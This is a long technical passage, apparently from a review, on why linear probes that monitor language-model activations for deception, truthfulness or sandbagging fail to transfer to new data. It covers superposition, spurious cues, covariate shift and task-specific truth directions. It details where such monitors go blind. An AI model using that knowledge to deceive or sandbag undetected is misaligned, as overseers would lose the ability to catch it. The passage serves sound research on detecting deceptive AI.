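The harder part of the proof shows that no other arrangement does much better. If d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one interferes with the other's probe by more than ε/k. This produces so many pairs that at least one probe gets that much interference from each of 2k other features. At least k of those features push the probe's score in the same direction, so an input that activates exactly k of these causes an error above ε.

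A detector only has to determine whether a feature is present, not estimate its strength. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for this easier task and show that the bound still holds for probes with an added constant and a monotonic activation function.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a million features (m), 100 of them active at once (k). Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, so a typical layer, with 4,096, is large enough only for nonlinear recovery. These figures assume that the unknown constant factors equal 1, and 100 active features is well outside the range that mainly interests Garg and colleagues, where k is comparable to log m. The example therefore shows how the two requirements scale, and nobody knows the true values of m and k for a language model. A layer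 with 4,096 dimensions is enough to make a million features linearly readable if no more than four are active at once, given the explicit constants from the random construction and an error tolerance of 0.5.

The lower bound is also a worst-case result. It requires one fixed set of probes to be right about every feature in every possible combination. Vompa shows that for typical inputs, with random feature directions, about k log m dimensions are enough even for linear probes. For any one probe, the chance that interference exceeds ε is at most

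2 exp(−dε²/2k)

With 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features and a tolerance of 0.5, this is 1.2%. A monitor for a single concept could therefore be right about 99% of the time, even if probes for up to 12,000 of the million features were wrong on the same input. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

The bound shows that a probe that is accurate on average can still fail on some combinations of features. If those combinations are rare in the source data and common in the target data, the probe will fail on the target data. But the bound does not imply that a linear probe for deception must fail, because a network could keep that one feature easy to read by making others harder to read.

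### Sparse inference with and without the true directions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Each example activates a few features at random strengths between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compresses them into fewer dimensions. The label is positive if the first feature's strength exceeds 0.5. Whenever the first feature is active, the other active features come from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. Only the combinations are new in the test, so a probe that has learned to rely on the features that appeared with the first one in training will fail.

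The researchers kept 10 features active at a time and raised the total number of features from 50 to 10,000. They fitted a linear readout to the true strengths of all the features and measured how well the recovered strengths correlated with the true ones. At 10,000 features, the average correlation was below 0.1, but the readout for the labelled feature alone still had an AUROC of about 0.93 on the new combinations. The collapse was therefore in reading all the features together. Scarce data may explain part of it, because at 10,000 features a typical feature was active in only about five of the 5,000 training examples.

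Their alternative to a probe is sparse inference. This method needs a dictionary W, a matrix whose columns are the feature directions. For each activation separately, it searches for the strengths h that minimize

½‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalizes the mismatch between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, so most end up at zero. The algorithm, FISTA, starts with all strengths at zero. At each step, it adjusts them to reduce the mismatch, then shrinks them all a little and sets the smallest to exactly zero.

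In the three-feature example, two explanations fit the activation (1, 1) equally well: the middle feature at strength 1.41, or the two outer features at strength 1 each. Sparse inference selects the explanation with the lower total strength, 1.41 rather than 2, so it correctly identifies the middle feature. Once the dictionary is given, the search does not use information about which feature combinations were common in the training data.

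With the true dictionary, sparse inference classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, regardless of the number of features. The compressed activations therefore still contained the information needed to classify them, despite superposition.

In a real model the dictionary is unknown and has to be learned, and this step limited the method's accuracy. The researchers alternated between estimating the features' strengths and improving their directions. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, this reached 88% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 68% for a linear probe. It worked poorly with thousands of features. At 5,000, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, and at 10,000 the method was less accurate than a linear probe.

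Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary together with a fast one-step encoder, had the same problem. Replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping the learned dictionary left the correlation with the true strengths at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, whereas the alternating method, using its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed the problem to the encoder in their conference proceedings abstract, where they reported that replacing it helped substantially, but they attribute it to the dictionary in their updated paper.

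There is much less evidence from language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts, so they could test real activations only on familiar kinds of data. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, sparse inference with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%.

### A random network can also pass a linear probe

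A linear probe can thus fail even though the network represents the concept linearly. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a probe succeeds on a network that has learned nothing. A wide layer with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of them, some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth function of the input. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a finite width is enough, and their bound on it grows in proportion to the number of quantities to be read and inversely with the squared error allowed.

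A probe can therefore score well on familiar data under two different geometries. In one, called a linear world model, the activations lie close to a flat plane, and moving across the plane changes the quantities of interest. In the other, the activations lie on a curved surface in many dimensions. A weighted sum of the activations can still recover the quantities there, but most of the variation in the activations is unrelated to that sum. A probe fitted to one part of the surface may not work on another.

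They propose three diagnostics for telling these apart:

- **Reverse predictivity** turns the probe around. It predicts the activations linearly from the quantities of interest and measures the share of variance explained (R²).
- **Spectral concentration** takes the directions in which the activations vary most and measures how far variation along them is a linear function of the quantities.
- **Out-of-distribution generalization** trains the probe under one condition and tests it under another.

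In the simulation, the input encodes the position of a point in a square through 256 random cosine functions, and three two-layer networks process it. One keeps its random weights. The other two are trained to report the position, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the third diagnostic, the probe is trained on points within 0.8 of the centre and tested on points further out. The results below are for a width of 1,024.

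| Network | Probe R², familiar data | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Probe R², points further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.892 |
| Trained | 1.000 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | close to 1 | 1.000 |

An ordinary probe score cannot distinguish the three networks. At a width of about 100, the random network was already as readable as the trained ones. The loss on points further out is modest and shrinks as the random network gets wider. Reverse predictivity is also only a rough guide to that loss, since the network trained without weight decay scored just 0.78 and still extrapolated almost perfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues treat the diagnostics as necessary conditions, so a low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen quantities, but a high score does not prove that there is one.

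Trained vision models fell between the two geometries. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, an image model from Meta, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 when the probe was tested on the drawing style it was trained on, and 0.65 on a different style. For the same architecture with random weights, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. At practical widths, then, positions are much harder to read from a random network than from a trained one, so the proof about very wide networks does not explain away the success of probes. The proof does mean that a high source score is weak evidence of performance on a different target. Kutluozen and colleagues have not yet applied the diagnostics to language models.

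### Failures that this explanation can and cannot cover

The main objection to this explanation is that linear probes trained on the target data often do well, as they did for sandbagging in Yoo and Skapars's experiment and for instruction following in Checkervarty's. Most of the loss in those cases is therefore transfer loss, not family loss.

A high T→T score is not conclusive evidence that a linear probe can read the concept across datasets, because the target dataset can be narrow too. Suppose that in the three-feature example every source activation has strength 1 and every target activation has strength 2. A threshold of 1.2 on the coordinate sum classifies the source perfectly, and a threshold of 2.4 does the same for the target. No single linear probe can classify both datasets correctly, however. The point (1, 1) lies between the two positive activations, one from each dataset, and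 also between the two negatives at strength 2, so such a probe would have to place it both above and below its threshold.

Training one linear probe on the source and target data together can show whether they lack a shared linear readout. If this joint probe does clearly worse than separate linear probes for each, and a nonlinear probe trained on the same combined data does not, the lack of a shared linear readout is a good explanation for the failure to generalize. This explanation looks weak for truthfulness, because *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a direction that works across domains, even though probes trained on narrow data fail to transfer.

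The explanation remains plausible where T→T is low for linear probes and much higher for flexible probes trained on the same examples. The exclusive-or label is the extreme case. The explanation is also plausible for monitors that must track thousands of concepts at once, because the lower bound applies to that task, and for inputs that activate unusually many concepts or combine familiar ones in new ways. Barin-Pacela and colleagues have demonstrated failures on such inputs only in synthetic data.

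## The view that training data lead the probe to the wrong direction

The second explanation is that the source data lead the probe to the wrong direction. Many directions separate the source examples, and the fitting procedure may choose one that depends on a confounder. The probe then fails if the confounder no longer tracks the concept in the target data. This explanation fits cases like Yoo and Skapars's sandbagging experiment, where a linear probe trained on target data succeeds.

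### What an error in the weights costs

Under covariate shift, the distribution of activations, p(x), differs between the source and the target, but the relation between activation and label, p(y|x), stays the same. If that relation changes, the same activation can be a positive example in the source and a negative one in the target. This could happen if annotators count sarcasm as deception in one dataset but not in the other. More source data cannot fix this, because even a probe that has learned the source relation perfectly will mislabel such activations in the target.

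Analyses of linear models often need only a weaker assumption. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, assume that a single direction w* is the best linear predictor on both distributions. The cost of using some other weights w then follows in a few steps. Write the label as y = w* · x + e, where e is whatever w* leaves unexplained. The probe's error on one example is

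y − w · x = e − (w − w*) · x

Squaring this and averaging over the target gives

E[e²] − 2(w − w*) · E[e x] + (w − w*)ᵀ M (w − w*)

Here M = E[x xᵀ] is the target's second-moment matrix. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀMu is the mean square of the target activations along u. The middle term is zero, because if e were correlated with any coordinate of x, adjusting w* would reduce the error, and w* would not be the best linear predictor. The first term is the loss that remains even for the best linear probe. The last term is the transfer loss, measured in squared error instead of bits:

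(w − w*)ᵀ M (w − w*)

The same formula holds for the source, with the source's matrix. If the source activations never vary along some direction, an error in the weights along it doesn't increase the training loss. On the target, that error increases the loss by its squared size times the mean square of the target activations along the same direction, which may be large.

### Truth and a surface cue

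In a small invented example, a statement's truth t is +1 or −1, and so is a surface cue s, such as whether the statement is long or short. The network stores the cue three times as strongly as the truth, so the activation is (t, 3s). The probe has to predict t, and the direction (1, 0) does this perfectly on any data.

Suppose s equals t throughout the source data. Then the only activations are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the labels exactly. The correct weights (1, 0) satisfy this condition, but so do (0, ⅓), which make the score depend only on the cue. The smallest weights that fit exactly are (0.1, 0.3), and the difference of means points in the same direction. These smallest weights give the score 0.1t + 0.9s, so its sign always matches the cue.

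| Data | Score | Squared error | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, cue agrees with truth | t | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Target, cue independent of truth | 0.1t + 0.9s | 1.62 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Target, cue reversed | −0.8t | 3.24 | 0% | 0 |

The formula gives the same errors. The weights are off by (−0.9, 0.3), which is at right angles to both source activations, so the source error is zero. When the cue is independent, M has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the error is 0.81 + 9 × 0.09 = 1.62. A probe that always answered 0 would have an error of 1. The AUROC of 0.75 is higher than the accuracy because, among statements with the same cue, the probe still ranks the true ones above the false ones.

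No algorithm could reliably do better with these source data, because they contain nothing that distinguishes truth from the cue. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) show in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* that if the source activations lie in a subspace and vary equally in all its directions, penalized linear regression finds the correct direction's projection onto that subspace, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. In the example, projecting the correct direction (1, 0) onto the line through (1, 3) gives (0.1, 0.3). They also show that if the correct direction lies inside the source subspace, adjusting the penalty raises or lowers source and target error together. In the example it lies outside, and relaxing the penalty from very strong to none cuts the source error from 1 to 0 but raises the error on the independent target from 1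 to 1.62.

If the probe must fit the source data exactly, one source example with the cue reversed is enough to determine the weights, because it adds the condition w₁ − 3w₂ = 1 and only (1, 0) satisfies both conditions. With a penalty on large weights, a few more reversed examples are necessary. If the penalty is 0.1 times the squared length of w and 1% of the examples have the cue reversed, the weights are about (0.33, 0.22). The cue still determines the sign of the probe's output, so accuracy is 99% on the source and 50% on the independent target. With 5% reversed, the weights are about (0.67, 0.10), and the probe classifies every example in both distributions correctly.

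The difference of means benefits much less from such examples. It averages each class without selecting a direction that explains the exceptions, so the cue outweighs truth until the cue is reversed in more than 44% of the source examples.

### Why fitting favours strong cues

In the example, the probe relies mostly on the cue because the network stores it more strongly than truth. To change a score by 1, the probe needs a weight of 1 on truth but only ⅓ on the cue, and the fitting procedure favors small weights. If the network stored the cue at strength c instead of 3, truth and the cue would contribute to the score in the ratio 1 to c² in the exact fit with the smallest weights. At c = 0.3, truth would supply 92% of the score and the probe would generalize.

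Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, prove a general version for logistic regression. They rescale the activations so that every direction of variation has a variance of 1, which is called whitening. In these coordinates, the usual penalty on squared weights becomes

Σ vₖ²/λₖ

where vₖ is the probe's weight on direction k and λₖ is the original variance along it. Using a direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore costs a hundred times as much. Removing the penalty does not remove the preference. If some linear probe separates the training data perfectly, unpenalized gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

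In real data the cue usually has exceptions, and in the truth-and-cue example a handful of them is enough to distinguish truth from the cue. Yet classifiers can still rely on a partly reliable cue even when the true feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear boundary suffices. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two mechanisms that cause this.

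One is geometric. Real examples of a concept vary, and a probe needs larger weights to classify many of them correctly than to classify a few. Using the true features alone, it needs weights of length L_all for the whole training set but only L_min for the minority of examples that contradict the cue. It can save weight by using the cue for the majority and the true features mainly for the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that for a cue with values +1 and −1, the max-margin classifier's weight on the cue lies between

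1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, where r = L_min/L_all

If the exceptions need 1% of the length, the weight on the cue is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example that scored only 1. As the cue becomes less reliable and the exceptions more numerous, r approaches 1 and the upper bound approaches zero.

The other mechanism comes from stopping training after a finite time, and it operates even where the max-margin classifier ignores the cue. Let truth and the cue both have strength 1, with weights a and b, and let the cue agree with truth with probability p. Under exponential loss, which behaves much like logistic loss here, the average loss is

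p e^(−a−b) + (1 − p) e^(−a+b)

For any weight a on truth, the best weight b on the cue is ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 when the cue is right 90% of the time. The weight on truth keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time, so the cue's share of the score shrinks very slowly. In the 90% case, the probe classifies every training example correctly once a exceeds 1.1, but it can still misclassify examples from a target dataset where the cue is stronger. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by duplicating the training images that agreed with a cue until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not move the max-margin boundary, yet networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue.

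Holstege and colleagues tested a case closer to a probe's situation, with a strong cue and many irrelevant dimensions. They generated 1,000 training examples in up to several thousand dimensions. One coordinate carried the true feature, another carried a cue five times as strong that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. Ordinary logistic regression classified most examples by the cue and memorized the exceptions using the noise. Whitening the activations first gave nearly perfect accuracy on data with an uninformative cue, as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and still helped a great deal when there were more. In the latter case, their theorem for large samples implies that the true feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the cue about 0.02.

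Whitening needs a good estimate of the activations' covariance, which is hard to get from fewer examples than dimensions, and a poor estimate inflates noise directions. Whitening also cannot help if the cue always matches the concept in the source data, because the source activations then do not vary in the direction that would distinguish them.

Evidence from language models does not fit this account neatly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes trained on medical statements in textbook style. On the style of writing furthest from the textbook style, the difference of means had an AUROC 0.070 higher on average than logistic regression, the opposite of what the truth-and-cue example would suggest. The paper attributes this gap to the logistic probe's penalty on large weights, which it says tied the probe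 too closely to the textbook data. That seems doubtful, since with balanced classes a stronger penalty turns logistic regression towards the difference of means. A nonlinear probe gained only 0.037 on average over the linear one, so the losses don't seem to be mainly due to linear probes being unable to read the concept either.

### A bound on target error

The best-known guarantee for classifiers under distribution shift comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any probe h in a family, the share of target examples that it misclassifies satisfies

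target error ≤ source error + D + λ

D is the largest difference, across all pairs of probes in the family, between how often the two probes disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single probe in the family achieves.

The proof compares h with this best joint probe, h*. On the target, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most D. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

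In the truth-and-cue example, the source error is 0, and λ is 0 because (1, 0) is always right. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) never disagree on the source, but they disagree on half of the independent target and on all of the reversed one. D is therefore 0.5 for the independent target and 1 for the reversed one, which are also the errors of (0, 1) on those targets. High source accuracy and the existence of a probe that works on both source and target are therefore not enough to ensure that the trained probe generalizes. The source must also contain the cases on which competing probes would disagree.

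D does not depend on labels, so researchers can estimate it from unlabelled activations by training a classifier to tell source from target. But the guarantee is too loose to be useful in practice for probes. The theorem adds an allowance for estimating D from m examples of each distribution, 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where d measures the family's flexibility and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For linear probes on activations of 4,096 numbers, d is 4,097. With 100,000 examples from each distribution, the allowance is about 4, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take roughly 260 million examples from each. Researchers cannot estimate λ without target labels.

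D and λ are still needed even if we assume covariate shift. In an example from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), the source examples lie at odd multiples of a small step along a line and are all negative, while the target examples lie at even multiples and are all positive. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. D is tiny, and each distribution has a threshold that classifies it perfectly. Yet the best threshold for the source misclassifies nearly the whole target. The paper proves that no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed if the only assumptions are covariate shift and either a small D or a small λ.

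### Reweighting the source data

If unlabeled target activations are available, one remedy is to reweight the source data to resemble the target. Importance weighting multiplies each source example's loss by q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is how common the activation x is in the target and p(x) is how common it is in the source. Under covariate shift, the weighted source loss has the same expected value as the target loss.

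The method requires the source to contain every kind of activation that occurs in the target. In the original example, half of the independent target consists of the activations (1, −3) and (−1, 3). Their weights would be infinite, and the source has no examples to apply them to. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that incomplete coverage is typical of high-dimensional problems.

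Partial coverage makes the estimates noisy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 source examples have the cue reversed. To match the independent target, each of these needs a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5. The penalized fit is then about (0.91, 0), which is the right direction. But the 10 reversed examples now carry half of the total weight, so mislabelling one of them would make the fit much worse. The weighted sample is only as informative as about 40 equally weighted examples.

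Even with full coverage, reweighting may leave a probe unchanged. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) considers linear models with more dimensions than training examples. However the examples are weighted, each gradient step adds a combination of them to the model's parameters. If the examples are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so weighted and unweighted regression reach the same solution. With logistic loss, both tend towards the max-margin classifier. Zhai trained models on images of five handwritten zeros and a one, with and without extra weight on the one, and they converged to nearly the same direction. The weighting mattered only with early stopping, a change in the data, or a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. A probe trained on 590 conversations, as in Checkervarty's experiment, would also have more dimensions than examples if each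 conversation supplied one activation of 4,096 numbers.

Reweighting is also risky. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, but reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and ruins it on the other.

### When linear probes extrapolate

A linear probe can generalize to activations quite unlike its training data under certain conditions. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, study a regression problem where the label is a linear function of k underlying features. They assume that the pretrained network has learned nearly the right features and that the training data vary along every feature direction. As the network's features approach the right ones, the linear probe's error goes to zero, even on data far outside the training data. The truth-and-cue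 example fails only the condition on training data, because it has two feature directions but its training data vary along only one line.

Kumar and colleagues compared linear probing with fine-tuning, which also changes the network, on ten shifts in image classification, such as from sketches to photographs. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate on the source data (85.1% against 82.9%), but linear probing was more accurate on the shifted data (66.2% against 59.3%). They attribute this to fine-tuning changing the features only in directions the training data cover. The result favours leaving the network unchanged, as probes do, but it does not show that the probes found the best direction. The probes' accuracy also fell on the shifted data, and without probes trained on that data, we cannot tell how much of the drop came from harder images.

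Newer work on linear regression makes the cost of thin coverage more precise. Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound on target error that holds for every algorithm. If source and target vary along the same independent directions, and the number of examples n is large, each direction contributes roughly

σ²τ/(nρ)

where σ² is the label noise, τ is the target's variance along the direction and ρ is the source's. A direction with a hundredth of the source variance needs a hundred times as many examples for the same error. If the source variance is zero, this approximation breaks down, and the bound levels off at a value that no amount of source data reduces.

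The best possible estimator in this setting applies a linear transformation to the best estimator for the source. Computing the transformation requires the second-moment matrices of the source and target data but no target labels, so a developer could estimate it from unlabelled activations. The transformation balances the noise in poorly covered directions against the harm of ignoring them, but it cannot recover a direction along which the source data never vary.

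Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for regression on the outputs of a wide random layer. Once the model has more parameters than training examples, adding parameters never increases its error under shift. But they assume that the inputs vary in every direction, and they draw the correct direction at random, regardless of where the variance lies. These assumptions rule out a perfect confounder, which is the case where the truth-and-cue probe fails.

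### Whether real shifts are covariate shifts

Covariate shift in the strict sense may hold trivially for a language model's activations. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so if a label depends only on the text so far, each activation has one correct label wherever it occurs. The odd and even multiples on a line also satisfy the assumption trivially. To generalize, a linear probe also needs a single direction that works well on both distributions.

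The assumption can also hold for the full activation and fail for a part of it. Suppose a probe receives only the cue coordinate, 3s, which is +3 and −3 equally often in both the source and the reversed target. This coordinate predicts the source labels perfectly, but in the target each value has the opposite label. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, use a counterexample of this kind against methods that look for features with the same distribution in source and target, because such features can have low source error and still fail in the target.

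*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) extends the point to variables that no representation of the text contains, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. If two deception datasets have different annotators, the relation between activation and label can change between them even if it stays the same once the annotator's identity is taken into account. The paper bounds the resulting error by how strongly the omitted variables affect the labels and how much their distribution shifts. Without target labels, researchers have to assume values for both.

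In experiments on real activations, it is hard to tell whether the relation changed or the probe's direction was badly chosen. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that linear probes for whether a model's answer is correct did well when trained and tested on each dataset separately but poorly across datasets, especially those with long answers. It concludes that the relation between activations and correctness appears to change. However, the same pattern arises in the truth-and-cue example, where the relation does not change. Separate probes for the original source and the reversed target have the weights (0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, −0.3), with a cosine similarity of −0.8. Each is perfect on its own data and always wrong on the other's, yet a probe with the weights (1, 0) is right on both.

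A plausible confounder does not settle the question either. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language learners' proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on unfamiliar collections of texts, and argues that the probes had relied on the texts' language and topic. That would fit this explanation well, but different collections may also grade proficiency by different standards, in which case the relation between activation and label would change too.

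A joint probe, trained on labelled examples from both distributions, is more informative here too, because its combined error on new examples estimates λ. If that error is low, a shared direction exists and training on the source data failed to find it. If the error stays high even with ample data, improving the source data alone will not produce a linear probe that works on both distributions.

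## The view that there is no single internal state to find

A probe could also fail to transfer because its label does not match any single internal state. Researchers hold two versions of this view. In the first, a model represents truth or deception differently for each task or context, so a direction that works for trivia questions is little use for arithmetic. In the second, words such as "belief" and "deception" may not refer to any internal state of the model, in which case a probe that scores well has picked up something else that matches the labels.

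### A separate direction for each task

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on four models and ten datasets to predict whether a model's answer to a question was right. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a reply about the capital of Connecticut. For one model's answers to trivia questions, reading those tokens instead of the last one raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. But the probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Between other tasks, they did no better than simple measures of the probability the model gave to its own words. Orgad and colleagues concluded that language models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

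*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared the probes' directions as well as their scores. Three open models answered questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model graded the answers, and logistic regression probes learned to predict the grade from the activation at the end of each answer. Probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between those datasets and the ones on biology or mathematics.

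For most pairs of tasks, the two probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The highest similarity, above 0.7, was between the probes for two of the factual datasets. Pairs with more similar directions transferred better, although similarity accounted for only about a third of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Most pairs of sparse probes had less than 15% overlap in the coordinates they used.

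They then tried to overcome the problem by combining tasks:

- A linear probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh.
- The best weighted combination of the six other tasks' probes, fitted with the seventh task's own labels, also fell short.
- A mixture of 16 small nonlinear probes, with a gate that chose among them for each input, did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six tasks.
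- A single linear probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than seven separate ones.

Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth and that these are "irreconcilable". The last result fits badly with that word, because a probe can read correctness from one direction in all seven tasks. They argue instead that the seven separate directions overlap little. Adding up the weights of the seven probes gave a probe about as good as the joint one, and they say that much overlap would have caused interference.

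### Why poor transfer does not settle the question

Two invented networks show that this argument does not work. The first extends the truth-and-cue example. All datasets share the truth coordinate, but each also has its own cue, which always matches the truth in that dataset and is random in the others. The second network stores truth along a different coordinate for each dataset and leaves the other datasets' coordinates at zero. For both networks, we train probes on two datasets, using the smallest weights that fit the labels exactly.

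| | Shared truth, separate cues | Separate truth directions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two probes | 0.1 | 0 |
| AUROC of each probe on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| AUROC of a joint probe on each dataset | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC of the summed probes on each dataset | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC of the joint probe on a third dataset | 1 | 0.5 |

In both networks, the probes are nearly at right angles and transfer badly, while the joint probe and the summed probes classify perfectly. The networks differ most clearly on a third dataset. Training on two datasets with different cues has removed both cues from the joint probe's weights, so it still works on the third if the network represents truth the same way across datasets.

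The failure on the seventh task is therefore Azizian and colleagues' best evidence for separate directions. It is not conclusive, because the six training tasks may share cues, such as answer length, that a joint probe would rely on. A stronger test would train the probe on a larger and more varied set of tasks. Performance on new tasks should then rise if tasks share a direction and stay low if each has its own. The cross-domain direction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is some evidence that they share one.

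Low cosine similarity between probe directions is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. In the 3,584 dimensions of the model that Azizian and colleagues mainly studied, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so 0.3 is far higher than unrelated directions would give. Some of that similarity may arise only because penalized probes all favour directions in which activations vary a lot. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared correctness directions from science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions in five models. No pair exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17. The disjoint sparse probes are also weaker evidence than they look, because when several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse fit tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can change which one it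 keeps.

Whether a probe generalizes also depends on what its labels measure. Orgad, Azizian and their colleagues probed for whether the model's answer was correct, which depends on the world as well as on the model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model can be mistaken, and that a detector shouldn't be expected to find this. If a model has learned a falsehood, it may not have any internal state that marks the resulting answer as wrong. A probe for correctness may instead detect something like confidence, which could well take different forms in arithmetic and in trivia. Such a probe can fail to transfer even if the model has a general representation of truth.

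The claim that there is "no shared state" has content only if it means that no simple function of the activations gives the right label everywhere, or that the model itself uses no common state. Some function, however complicated, almost surely does give the right label everywhere, because the activations contain enough information to identify the text. Testing whether the model uses a common state requires changing activations as well as reading them. It would be good evidence of separate mechanisms if shifting activations along the arithmetic direction changed how a model handled errors in arithmetic but not in trivia, and shifting them along the trivia direction did the reverse.

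### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction can also stop matching its label within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each answer already filled in. A linear probe learned to tell factual answers from non-factual ones by the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They summarized its success as a margin:

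margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)], summing over all questions

A negative margin means the probe tends to rank the false answers higher. This happened when a prompt declared an "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The probe might therefore have been tracking which answer the situation called for. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples, labelled by the facts, to the training data. The resulting direction tended to rank the true answers higher even under that prompt.

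They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model comes to discuss its own consciousness. The margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but turned negative for questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" A conversation about the spiritual power of chakras had the same effect. The model's answers changed too, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. When the script had two models argue for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, and the conversations also had much less effect on a smaller model with 4 billion parameters.

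The model may encode truth differently as the conversation goes on. Alternatively, the direction may keep one meaning throughout, something like "what the current character would assert", which agrees with the facts in ordinary conversations. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role-play over a change in the model's knowledge. On that explanation, the probe has learned a confounder that the opposite-day examples did not remove, and the model might still represent the facts separately. Training a probe on many role-plays, always with factual labels, and testing it on new topics would help decide between these interpretations. The experiments cover few conversations and do not establish that the model uses the direction when it answers.

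### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, apply the idea of several encodings to deception. They trained 2,000 probes on the open model Gemma 2 9B, each using a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The model processed the same factual statement as its own reply after each instruction, and the probe learned to tell the two cases apart. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the subject.

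They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment, forgery and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

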